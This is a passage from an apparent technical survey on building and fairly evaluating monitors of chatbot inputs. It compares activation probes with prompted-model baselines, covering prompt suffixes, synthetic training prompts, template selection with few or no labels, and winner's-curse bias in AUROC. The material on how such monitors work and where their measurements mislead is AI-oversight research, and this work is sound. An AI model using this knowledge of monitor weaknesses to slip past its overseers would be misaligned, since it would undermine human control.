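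Prompted probing requires extra computation because Tillman and Mossing's template rewrites the conversation as plain text inside a new message, so the model has to process it again. This removes much of the computational savings that made probes attractive for monitoring.

The evidence that a relevant question helps is mixed. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (2025) trained probes on language models' representations of texts under different task prompts and found that prompts relevant to the task didn't reliably produce better representations than other prompts. One possible explanation in the paper is that the models may not have had enough pre-training to make good use of prompts.

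### Which part of the question helps

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) examines the parts of the appended question. Fomin had earlier shown how much worse malicious-prompt detectors perform on unfamiliar datasets, and this study uses the same leave-one-dataset-out test. It covers 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B.

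The researchers appended a short suffix after the user's message and applied the probe at the suffix's last token. The main suffix is 29 tokens long. The model processes the suffix using a copy of its stored computation, so it doesn't have to process the message a second time. The system then discards the copy, so the chatbot's reply is unaffected.

Every suffix begins with the same two-word warning. One continues with an irrelevant fact about the ocean, and another with an instruction to read the message carefully. In the others, the model must make some kind of decision, and in most of those it must begin its answer by naming a class. In the A/B version, the classes are "A" and "B", with no explanation of what the letters mean. The table shows how much each suffix changes the average AUROC of a probe that reads a single token, compared with no suffix.

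| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.013 |
| Read carefully | −0.004 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| Make a decision, in prose | +0.021 | −0.003 | +0.004 |
| Classify by grammar | +0.020 | +0.009 | +0.023 |
| Classify by length | −0.016 | +0.012 | +0.031 |
| Classify as A or B | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |

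On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless letters did about as well as the real classes. David and Fomin conclude that the format of a classification task improves the ranking and that the named criterion adds little. The A/B suffix would be useless for a prompted baseline, because the prompt doesn't define which letter means malicious. A probe can use it because it learns from the training labels which activations go with which class. Giving a prompted model and a prompted probe the same template therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since the template may work well for only one of them.

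In the Llama column, classifying by length lowered the AUROC, so the format doesn't always help. The small loss for "read carefully" comes from a single dataset, mosscap, where the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. On the other eight datasets, that suffix raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, nearly half as much as the malicious-or-benign suffix did. Some of the benefit seems to come from appending any instruction at all.

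This is more obvious for probes that combine activations from many tokens. David and Fomin tested four such probes and found that suffixes helped nearly all of them. At each model's main layer, the irrelevant fact, a sentence about the ocean, added an average of 0.015 on Llama, 0.009 on Qwen and 0.020 on Gemma across the four probes. The malicious-or-benign suffix added 0.019, 0.005 and 0.027. The irrelevant fact therefore gave most of the malicious-or-benign suffix's gain on Llama and Gemma, and a larger gain on Qwen. The best suffix also varied from probe to probe, so a developer would have to choose it on development data, as with a prompted baseline's template.

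Naming the real classes mattered much more when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the single-token probe on Llama caught 31% of malicious prompts with no suffix, 22% with the A/B suffix and 51% with the malicious-or-benign suffix. The two suffixes had almost the same AUROC, so a developer who used AUROC to choose between them could easily pick the one that misses far more malicious prompts. David and Fomin caution that detection at this threshold is noisy, but the malicious-or-benign suffix did better than the A/B suffix on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma. On Qwen there was almost no difference.

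They also advise keeping the named classes broad. Suffixes tailored to a particular benchmark overfitted, so their advantage didn't carry over to other types of input. David and Fomin give no figures for this and call it preliminary, because they tested only one type of input and the effect of wording may be confounded with differences between data sources. If the finding holds up, a suffix can fit the quirks of its development data even without trained weights of its own.

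### Prompts that write the training data

A probe whose input contains no question can still depend on a prompt, because developers often use a language model to write its training texts. McKenzie's team first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but the texts relied too heavily on a few telltale words. The team then had GPT-4o invent a range of situations before writing messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages.

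Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much these prompts can matter. The probes were trained on Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. For six of the 14 test sets, Claude Opus 5 wrote five prompts of about 500 words each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then generated 600 training texts from each prompt, and Checkervarty trained a separate probe on each prompt's texts.

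With 590 training texts, the gap between the best and worst of the five probes ranged from 0.01 to 0.23 AUROC, depending on the test set. The smallest and largest gaps both came from tests of whether a model answers the user's latest question or repeats an earlier answer, the smallest when the user supplied documents and the largest in ordinary dialogue. Across redraws of the training texts from the same collection, AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.004 to 0.016, so random variation in the training texts can't explain the larger gaps.

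Two of the six test sets come from McKenzie's study. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's results to estimate where its AUROC would level off with more data. Across the five prompts, that level ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and from 0.74 to 0.91 on ToolACE. Both ranges are several times as wide as the 0.013 gap between McKenzie's probe and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, although Checkervarty used a different model and a different type of probe.

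These ranges probably overstate the variation a developer would see among sensible prompts, because one of the five prompts closely imitated the test set and the other four deliberately departed from its subject matter, cues or length. Claude had also read the test files before writing the prompts. Because of this test leakage, the best scores don't show what a developer could achieve without access to the test data. The ranges still show how much the training prompt can change a probe's score when the model and the number of texts stay the same.

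Checkervarty also compared a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave one example, with a detailed one that described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. With 590 texts, the detailed prompt raised the AUROC of high-stakes probes by 0.03 to 0.11, depending on which model wrote the texts. The AUROC of instruction-following probes rose by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four writing models and by 0.03 with the other. For probes for harmful replies, it rose by at most 0.03, and it fell by 0.03 with one writing model.

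A description like this gives the probe's developer information that the prompted model doesn't get from a plain template. If the probe and the baseline are meant to be tuned equally, the baseline's template should include the same description. None of McKenzie's four templates described the conversations, and Tillman and Mossing's template didn't either.

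## Choosing a prompt with few labelled examples or none

Writing more templates only strengthens a baseline if the developer can tell which one is best, and that usually takes labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers often didn't count those examples. A study might claim that a language model had learned a task from five solved examples, although the researchers had chosen the prompt using a much larger held-out set. They call this *tuned* few-shot learning. In *true* few-shot learning, the five examples are the only labelled data, so the developer must also use them to choose the prompt. They argue that researchers should compare a tuned few-shot method with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of labels, including those used to choose the prompt.

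### Two ways to choose with a handful of labels

Perez and colleagues tested two methods for selecting a prompt. In both, the developer puts some labelled examples in the prompt with their answers, asks the model about another example, and records the negative log-probability of the correct answer as the loss. The developer then chooses the prompt with the lowest average loss. Accuracy would be less useful for this because, with five examples, many prompts would get the same number right.

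In *leave-one-out cross-validation*, the model predicts the label of each example with all the others in the prompt. In *minimum description length*, it predicts the labels in order, with only the earlier examples in the prompt. The name comes from data compression, where the correct labels take fewer bits to store when the model gives them more probability.

Suppose a developer has three labelled messages and two templates, A and B. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for each message under each template.

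| Message asked about | Solved messages in prompt (cross-validation) | A | B | Solved messages in prompt (description length) | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2, M3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | none | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| M2 | M1, M3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | M1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| M3 | M1, M2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | M1, M2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average loss | | 0.34 | 0.36 | | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Cross-validation selects A and description length selects B, which does better when the prompt has fewer solved examples. Both choices are based on very little evidence. If A had assigned the correct answer for M2 a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5, cross-validation would have selected B too.

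If a template has no solved examples, the prompt never changes, so both methods give the average loss over the labelled examples. Average loss is a risky criterion for choosing a baseline that will be compared on AUROC, because adding a constant to every score changes the loss but not the ranking. Computing AUROC on the labelled examples avoids that problem but is coarse. Three positives and two negatives make only six positive-negative pairs, so several templates will often tie for first place.

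### How well the two methods worked

Perez and colleagues mainly used a benchmark of 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with an average of 12 prompts for each type. They tested nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, giving each model five labelled examples at a time and averaging the results over all 120 possible orders of the examples.

The chosen prompts were on average 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Perez's team picked the best prompts by their accuracy on the test data, so luck probably inflates those prompts' lead somewhat.

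Choosing a prompt could also lower accuracy. For models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. For all model sizes, there was a 27% chance that choosing lowered accuracy by about 13%. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen prompt was sometimes 40% worse than average. Penalising prompts whose loss varied a lot didn't help. The team also tried raising the number of examples to 40 on all but the largest models, and that didn't help either.

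Results were similar on three classification tasks with only three or four prompts each, a setup closer to that of someone building a monitoring baseline. On one of these tasks, choosing a prompt by cross-validation had a 20% chance of lowering the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy by 15%.

These figures are for models available in 2021 and may not hold for current chatbots. Later evidence from image classification suggests that the underlying problem is more general. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) used a few labelled images both to train classifiers and to rank them. Even the best ranking method tested had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true ranking. This task was harder than choosing a fixed template, because every image held out for ranking left fewer for training.

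Small samples also give noisy estimates whichever model is used. By the same approximation as for the moderation test sets, an AUROC of 0.90 measured on 20 positives and 20 negatives has a standard error of about 0.05. The prompted Llama-3.3-70B beat McKenzie's probe by 0.013, which is much smaller than that error. Scoring two templates on the same examples cancels some of the error, but 40 examples are still too few to distinguish templates whose AUROCs differ by 0.01 or 0.02.

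### What "zero-shot" means after a choice

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, though readers often take the term to mean that the method used no labels at all. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) objects that many zero-shot studies choose their template on a labelled development set, which a developer with no labels couldn't do. Perez and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. It reached high zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark after its developers had tuned the prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers reported that tuning the prompts alone added 5% to accuracy.

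McKenzie's prompted baselines also used labels in this way, but the choice was among only four templates. Such a choice can carry at most two bits of information from the labels to the classifier, while the same labels could set thousands of weights in a probe. Readers need to know both how many labels a method used and how much those labels could shape it.

Such a baseline could be honestly described as "No solved examples in the prompt and no weights trained; template chosen from four candidates by average AUROC on labelled development data", followed by the number of examples. Perez and colleagues also recommend listing every prompt considered, and they warn against reusing settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. A reused template can carry information from the labels even if the person reusing it has never seen them.

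Counting labels this way would also change plots like OpenAI's, which show a probe's AUROC against the number of labelled examples. A baseline whose template was chosen with 500 labels should be plotted at 500. OpenAI's own baseline, which uses one plain question per task, would be closer to zero.

### Choosing by perplexity

Several methods choose a template without any labels. The simplest uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

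perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)].

In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) insert a sample of inputs into each template, average the perplexity of the resulting prompts and choose the template with the lowest average. They expect a model to perform better with wording similar to text that was common in its training data. The method raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points with the language model OPT and 2.3 with Bloom.

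Lu and colleagues tested a version of this rule on eight Chinese datasets. With the model RoBERTa and handwritten templates, the rule beat choosing a template at random on all eight, by 5 to 13 points. Results were mixed for machine-generated templates, which differed less in perplexity. They also found that longer texts tend to get lower perplexity, so they kept their templates similar in length.

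The lowest-perplexity rule does not use the model's answers, which may explain why it is unreliable. Gonen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.77 between perplexity and accuracy when the largest OPT model sorted news articles by topic, so prompts with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate. For detecting offensive tweets, a task closer to monitoring, the correlation was 0.18 with the same model and −0.20 with Bloom.

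Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared label-free methods on 13 datasets, with 100 prompts for each. On average, the prompts with the lowest perplexity did no better than the average prompt. Yang's team suggests this is because their prompts put the input in many positions, whereas Gonen's team always put it first. McKenzie's four templates also varied the input's position, so perplexity would be a doubtful way to choose among them.

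### Choosing by mutual information

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, do look at the answers. Their rule is to choose the template with the highest mutual information between the inputs and the answers:

mutual information = H(average answer probabilities) − average of H(answer probabilities for each text).

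H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and zero when one answer is certain. The result is high when the model is confident about each text but doesn't give every text the same answer.

Suppose a template gives "high" a probability of 0.9 for two messages and 0.1 for two others. The average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each individual answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits. A template that gives 0.9 for all four messages has a mutual information of zero.

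Sorensen's team wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets. With the largest GPT-3, the rule closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's, and it found the best template on three datasets. It was less reliable for smaller models. With very few labelled examples, the rule chose better templates than selecting by accuracy on those examples, but with more labels, selecting by accuracy often worked better.

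The rule has two weaknesses when a baseline is judged by AUROC. First, it penalises a constant shift in the scores, which doesn't change the ranking. In the example, adding 4 to every log-odds score lowers the mutual information from 0.53 to 0.07 bits. Second, it can't detect a reversed ranking, because swapping the two answers for every text leaves the mutual information unchanged. The rule could therefore select a template like the one under which DeepSeek-Coder ranked repaired functions above vulnerable ones.

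Yang and colleagues found that no label-free method was best on all datasets. The best existing method chose prompts that scored 88% of the best prompt's macro-F1. They raised this to 97% by modifying the mutual information rule and dividing each answer's probability by its average over all texts, which corrects for a general bias towards one answer. They developed and tested these changes on the same 13 datasets, so the gain may be smaller on other datasets.

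Positives are also rarer in monitoring than in these tests. The mutual information rule favours templates that lead the model to give both answers about equally often, but very few of a chatbot's messages may be high-stakes. Running the rule on a balanced sample would help, but the developer would need labels to balance it.

### Choosing by agreement

With a good template, a model's answer should stay the same when an edit preserves a text's meaning and change when an edit reverses it. In *Zero-shot Approach to Overcome Perturbation Sensitivity of Prompts*, Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023) turned this idea into a score for templates used to classify reviews as positive or negative. They took sentences containing a word such as "great" and replaced that word with six synonyms, then with "terrible" and its synonyms. A template gets a point each time the answer stays the same after a synonym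 or flips after an opposite, so a template that always produces "positive" gets only half the points.

They started from a simple prompt, generated variations of it automatically and ranked them by this score. The table shows accuracy (in percent) with BERT-large, a model that fills in a missing word. The last two columns give the accuracy when the answer probabilities of the three or five highest-ranked templates are averaged.

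| Starting prompt | Reviews | Starting prompt alone | Top template | Top three averaged | Top five averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was …" | films (SST-2) | 61.2 | 74.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 |
| "It was …" | films (MR) | 57.9 | 69.8 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| "It was …" | products (CR) | 72.6 | 73.1 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| "The sentence was …" | films (SST-2) | 54.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 76.9 |
| "The sentence was …" | films (MR) | 54.4 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
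| "The sentence was …" | products (CR) | 56.6 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

The top template beat the starting prompt in every row, by 0.5 to 24 points. With the smaller BERT-base, the top template did slightly worse than "It was …" on product reviews.

The method suits sentiment because one word often determines the sentiment of a text. For high-stakes messages, a developer would have to write the edits by hand, for example changing "my insulin is inside" to "my sunglasses are inside". The developer would also have to know that this edit lowers the stakes, and that knowledge is a kind of label.

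Yang's team describes another way to use agreement, which needs no edits. It pools the answers of all the templates and picks the template that agrees with the pooled answer most often. Unlike mutual information, this method can reject a template that reverses the ranking, as long as most of the others rank correctly. It fails when most of the templates are bad.

### Averaging the scores instead of choosing

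A developer can also avoid the choice by running every template and averaging the log-odds scores for each text. This average is the signal u(x) from the earlier decomposition, so it leaves out the differences between templates. It includes any effect that all the templates share. For example, if every template uses "high" and "low" as its label words, the word "low" in "My blood sugar is low" will still pull the average towards the label "low".

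In the earlier example with six messages, templates A and B each had an AUROC of 0.89, and template C had 0.78. Averaging the scores from all three templates gives an AUROC of 0.89, because A and B outweigh C's errors. Averaging the scores from only A and C gives 0.78, no better than C alone.

Averaging log-odds across templates is safer than averaging probabilities, because a constant that a template adds to every text's log-odds doesn't affect the ranking. With averaged probabilities, a template whose answers are all close to 0, or all close to 1, contributes very little to the differences between texts.

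The evidence on averaging is mixed. In the table above, averaging three templates raised accuracy on both sets of film reviews when the starting prompt was "The sentence was …", but lowered it on all three datasets when the prompt was "It was …". Chakraborty and colleagues think averaging helps when the templates make independent mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues found that combining the five templates with the highest mutual information did at least as well as combining all 20 on seven of the eight datasets, so adding the other 15 brought little benefit and took four times as many model runs. Both studies measured accuracy, so part of any change could come from a shift in the threshold.

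For a comparison with a probe, averaging over a list of templates fixed in advance uses no labels to choose a template, so the score doesn't need correcting for the selection of a template that did well by chance. But running four templates takes about four times as much computation as running one.

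## How far the best of several prompts overstates its performance

Averaging several templates avoids a choice, but most developers want a single template, and they usually pick the one with the highest AUROC on the development split. That AUROC tends to be too high, because the template that comes first has probably had more luck with those examples than the others. The average amount by which the winner's measured score exceeds its true score is called the *selection bias*, or the winner's curse. (The true score is what the template would get on an unlimited supply of new examples.)

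The bias arises even though a prompted model has no weights to train, because picking the prompt with the best score is still a form of tuning. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point and adds that nested cross-validation helps less than it does for a trained classifier, since a fixed prompt normally gives the same answers however the researcher divides the data.

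### A formula for the bias

Suppose k templates all have the same true AUROC, A. Each measured AUROC has a standard error of s, and the errors of any two templates have a correlation of r, which is zero or more. If the errors are normally distributed, template i's measured AUROC is

A_i = A + s√r × Z₀ + s√(1 − r) × Z_i,

where Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_k are independent standard normal variables. Z₀ is luck that all the templates share, and Z_i is template i's own luck. Shared luck moves every score by the same amount, so the winner is simply the template with the largest Z_i. Since Z₀ is zero on average, the winner's expected AUROC exceeds A by

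bias = s × √(1 − r) × M_k,

where M_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normals. M_k is 0.56 for two templates, 1.03 for four, 1.49 for nine and 2.25 for fifty. It grows slowly, so going from four templates to fifty only about doubles the bias.

The correlation r is positive when all templates run on the same examples, because a high-stakes message that looks harmless under one template will often look harmless under the others. If the split contains unusually many such messages, the AUROCs of all the templates fall together. Running each template on separate examples would remove this correlation and make the bias larger. With r = 0.7, the bias is 55% of what it would be with r = 0.

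### The standard error of an AUROC

The usual approximation for s comes from the statisticians Hanley and McNeil. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, it is

s² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ × n₋),

Q₁ = A / (2 − A), Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Q₁ approximates the probability that two random positives both score above the same negative, and Q₂ the probability that one positive scores above two random negatives. The formula includes these terms because pairs that share an example are not independent.

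At an AUROC of 0.93, A² is 0.865, Q₁ is 0.869 and Q₂ is 0.896. For 278 examples, half of them positive, this gives

s² = (0.0651 + 138 × 0.0043 + 138 × 0.0314) / 139² = 0.00026,

so s is about 0.016. The table adds two other sizes and the bias from choosing the best of four equally good templates.

| Examples, half positive | Standard error | Bias, r = 0 | Bias, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
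| 278 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 2,984 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

McKenzie's prompted Llama-3.3-70B beat the probe by 0.013. With 86 examples, picking the highest-scoring of four equally good templates could by itself create a lead that large, even at r = 0.7. The choice of template didn't inflate McKenzie's result, though, because the lead comes from test scores.

Averaging over several datasets reduces the noise, but a small dataset limits the reduction. The average AUROC over three splits of the sizes in the table has a standard error of 0.011, and the split with 86 examples accounts for three quarters of its variance.

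### An inflated score and a wrong winner

The bias shrinks when one template is clearly better than the rest, because that template scores highest on almost any sample and its errors average out to nearly zero. If the true AUROCs of two templates differ by d, the measured difference has a standard deviation of D = s√(2(1 − r)). The bias is then D × φ(d/D), and the probability of choosing the worse template is Φ(−d/D), where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For 278 examples and r = 0.7, D is 0.012.

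| True difference in AUROC | Bias in the winner's score | Chance of choosing the worse template | Average AUROC lost by choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | – | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.0046 | 34% | 0.0017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0036 | 21% | 0.0021 |
| 0.03 | 0.0003 | 1% | 0.0002 |

The best template's score is most inflated when the templates are equally good, in which case it doesn't matter which one the developer picks. Picking the wrong template loses the most performance, on average, when the templates differ enough to matter but the difference is still easy to miss. Scoring the chosen template on an untouched test split removes the inflation but doesn't correct a wrong choice.

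These two harms affect a comparison with a probe in opposite directions. Reporting the winning template's development score overstates the prompted model's performance, while choosing the wrong template understates the performance it could have reached.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers more than two candidates. If the true scores are themselves normally distributed, with a standard deviation of t, their result becomes

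bias = s²(1 − r) × M_k / √(s²(1 − r) + t²).

Setting t to zero gives the earlier formula. For four templates, 278 examples and r = 0.7, raising t from 0 to 0.02 lowers the bias from 0.009 to 0.004.

### What small development splits miss

Very small development splits can hide large differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a system that judges whether claims are grounded in evidence each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but they differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out examples.

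The starting prompt's score can also be too low, which makes an improvement look even larger. *SPLICE* (2026) searches for prompts automatically. In one experiment on SST-5, a dataset of film reviews, its chosen prompt had an accuracy of 59.9% on the validation data (the development split) and 56.3% on the test data. The starting prompt had 54.0% and 56.2%. The gain was therefore 5.9 points on the validation data but 0.1 on the test data. Of that 5.8-point difference, 3.6 points came from the chosen prompt doing worse on the test data and 2.2 from the starting prompt doing better.

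*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests language models as checkers of clinical notes. Optimised prompts gained 5 to 7 points on 20 consultations, but the gain disappeared on 47 held-out ones. One of the gains came from eight cases that improved and three that got worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). To guard against such false gains, the researchers measured the original prompts on the held-out data before the search began, used that data only once more at the end, and adopted a new prompt only if it beat the original there.

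Comparing measured gains with the expected noise helps to identify which are real. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a search over nine candidates on 100 validation questions that found a gain of 1.3 points. The paper puts the selection noise at about 3.8 points, which matches the common approximation √(2 ln k) for M_k, but that approximation is too high for small k. With the exact value of 1.49, the noise is 2.7 points, close to the median of 2.6 in the paper's simulation of the best of nine candidates with no real gain. The observed gain is below all three noise figures. In another run, a gain of 6.0 points exceeded the noise, and 4.36 points of it carried over to the test set.

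### Checking the formula on identical candidates

Real experiments can't show the bias directly because nobody knows the true scores. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore simulated candidates that all had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and tested them on 500 shared questions of varying difficulty. They then compared the best candidate's score with that true accuracy. The simulation's settings imply a correlation of about 0.23 between candidates, which is enough to calculate the formula's result.

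| Candidates | Bias from the formula | Bias in the simulation | How often this system beat one with three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | 48.3% |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 2.3 points | 62.1% |
| 10 | 3.0 points | 3.1 points | 76.4% |
| 20 | 3.6 points | 3.7 points | 86.3% |
| 50 | 4.3 points | 4.0 points | 94.0% |

The last column matters most for comparing probes with prompts. Two equally good systems should each win about half the time, but a system scored by the best of fifty candidates beat one scored by the best of three 94% of the time. A study that tried fifty probe settings and three prompts, and reported the best of each on the same data, would similarly favour the probe.

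Zhang and colleagues propose a correction called SIREN, which works as follows:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a pool of examples that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every prompt on the scoring half. Give each prompt a weight proportional to e^(score/τ), so that better prompts count for more. The constant τ controls how much more.
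4. Score every prompt on the held-out half, and take the average using the weights from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random splits and average the results.
6. Reweight the examples at random 2,000 times to get a confidence interval, allowing for each example's effect on both the held-out scores and the weights.

Zhang and colleagues use smooth weights because picking a single winner made their intervals too narrow when two prompts performed similarly. In the worst case, those 95% intervals contained the right answer only 89.8% of the time.

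However, SIREN's weights produce something close to a plain average over the shortlist, while a developer building a baseline wants to know how well the chosen template will do. The main experiments set τ to 1 and use accuracies between 0 and 1, so prompts with accuracies of 0.40 and 0.30 get weights of about 52% and 48%. In the study's headline comparison, on mathematics questions with prompts from a random search, the winner scored on average 3.06 points above SIREN's reference value, but some of that gap is the difference between a good prompt and an average one.

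When Zhang's team compared each method with its own target on new data, the winning prompt's plain score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's score by 0.24. With only six or ten prompts on each shortlist and more than 1,000 questions in each evaluation pool, the plain score was already accurate.

### Estimating the bias by resampling

The same bias affects public leaderboards, where the model in first place is the best of many. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate it by resampling the benchmark's tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks and 173 models in their snapshot, they draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and find the model that does best on the draw. They subtract that model's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw, average the difference over 5,000 draws, and multiply by √(268/500), since a full set of tasks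 is less noisy than a smaller draw.

Some of the observed gaps between models are due to luck, but an ordinary bootstrap, which draws a full 500 tasks, treats them as real. Its estimate of the bias can therefore be wrong when models are nearly tied. The draws here are smaller than the original set to reduce this problem, since the added noise makes those gaps matter less in deciding which model wins.

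The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified both scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 0.90 points of this is inflation. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

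To test the correction, Xu's team chose the top model on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it on the other half. The average error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, it fell from 1.41 to 0.21. The method also gives a range of plausible ranks for each model, and these ranges could not separate 13 of the 173 models from the leaders.

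A developer could apply the same procedure to templates by resampling the development examples and recomputing each template's AUROC. But Xu and colleagues prove their result for averages of task scores, whereas AUROC is an average over pairs of examples, so the procedure would need to be tested separately for this use.

### How a development split wears out

The formula describes a single choice among k templates, but developers usually reuse the same split many times. They pick the best of four templates, look at its mistakes, write four variations and pick again. After five rounds, they have compared about 20 templates, and M_20 is 1.87. If all 20 were equally good, the bias with 278 examples and r = 0.7 would be 0.016, up from 0.009 after the first round. A paper that describes only the last four templates would understate the bias.

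Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing a selection set in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. The best of these replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set. Every round used the same selection set, and Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on 600 held-out questions. They tested two small versions of Qwen2.5 on sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

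The table shows how far the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain, in percentage points. The predictions use Hu and Tang's model, adjusted because the loop accepts only rewrites that seem better.

| Examples in the selection set | Rewrites accepted in the first round | Predicted for those rewrites | After 11 to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

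The predictions for the first round are good on average but can be far off for individual tasks. With 16 examples, the model predicted 7.0 points for Banking77, but the actual figure was 12.9.

The overstatement keeps growing after the first round, but each later step adds less than the model predicts for a fresh selection set. This may be because later rewrites have to beat the inflated score of an instruction that scored well by luck, which blocks some false improvements but may block real ones too. Drawing new examples each round would stop the luck from carrying over, but when Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs, it didn't raise the final accuracy.

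Starting with a strong instruction didn't prevent overstated gains. Hu and Tang tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, beginning with an instruction that already worked well. With 16 examples, the loops' reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and didn't change on Banking77. With 256 examples, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

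Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 fresh examples that the loop had never used removed the bias from the reported gain, on average. The typical error in a single run fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

### What automatic optimisers do to k

Automatic prompt optimisers can easily try many prompts, so k can be large. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested where their benefit comes from. On a logic task, generating five new prompts at each step and keeping the best on validation data worked significantly better than accepting each new prompt unchecked, but generating one prompt and checking it did not. The number of attempts therefore seems to have mattered more than the protection against bad prompts. Training on 100 batches of data can amount to 100 attempts, for which M_k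 is 2.51.

Hu and Tang also tested two existing optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA shows a language model the task model's mistakes, asks it for a better instruction and returns the candidate with the best validation score. With a fixed number of model calls, GEPA can test more candidates if the validation set is small. After 2,250 calls, it had 91 candidates with 16 validation examples and 9 with 256. Using 16 examples instead of 256 makes s four times as large and also raises M_k. If all candidates were equally good, these two changes together would make the bias more than six times as large.

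With 16 validation examples, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. With 256, they understated it by 1.9 points on TREC and overstated it by 3.7 on Banking77. GEPA's final prompts were about equally good with 16 or 256 examples, because the extra search with 16 made up for the noisier choice. MIPROv2 chooses from a largely fixed set of instructions, so the noisier choice left it with a worse prompt as well as an inflated score. On TREC, it gained 5.8 held-out points with 16 validation examples and 11.4 with 256.

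The formula is less reliable for optimisers than for a fixed list of templates. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what Hu and Tang's model predicts. They point out that the validation data had shaped GEPA's set of candidates before the final choice.

### Whether a few hand-written templates are safe

Choosing the best of four handwritten templates probably causes little overfitting. The researcher writes the templates before seeing any results, so they can't be adapted to the split. If they are variations on one question, their errors are probably highly correlated, which further reduces the upward bias in the best score. If they differ a lot in quality, as McKenzie's did for small models, the best template scores highest mostly because it is better.

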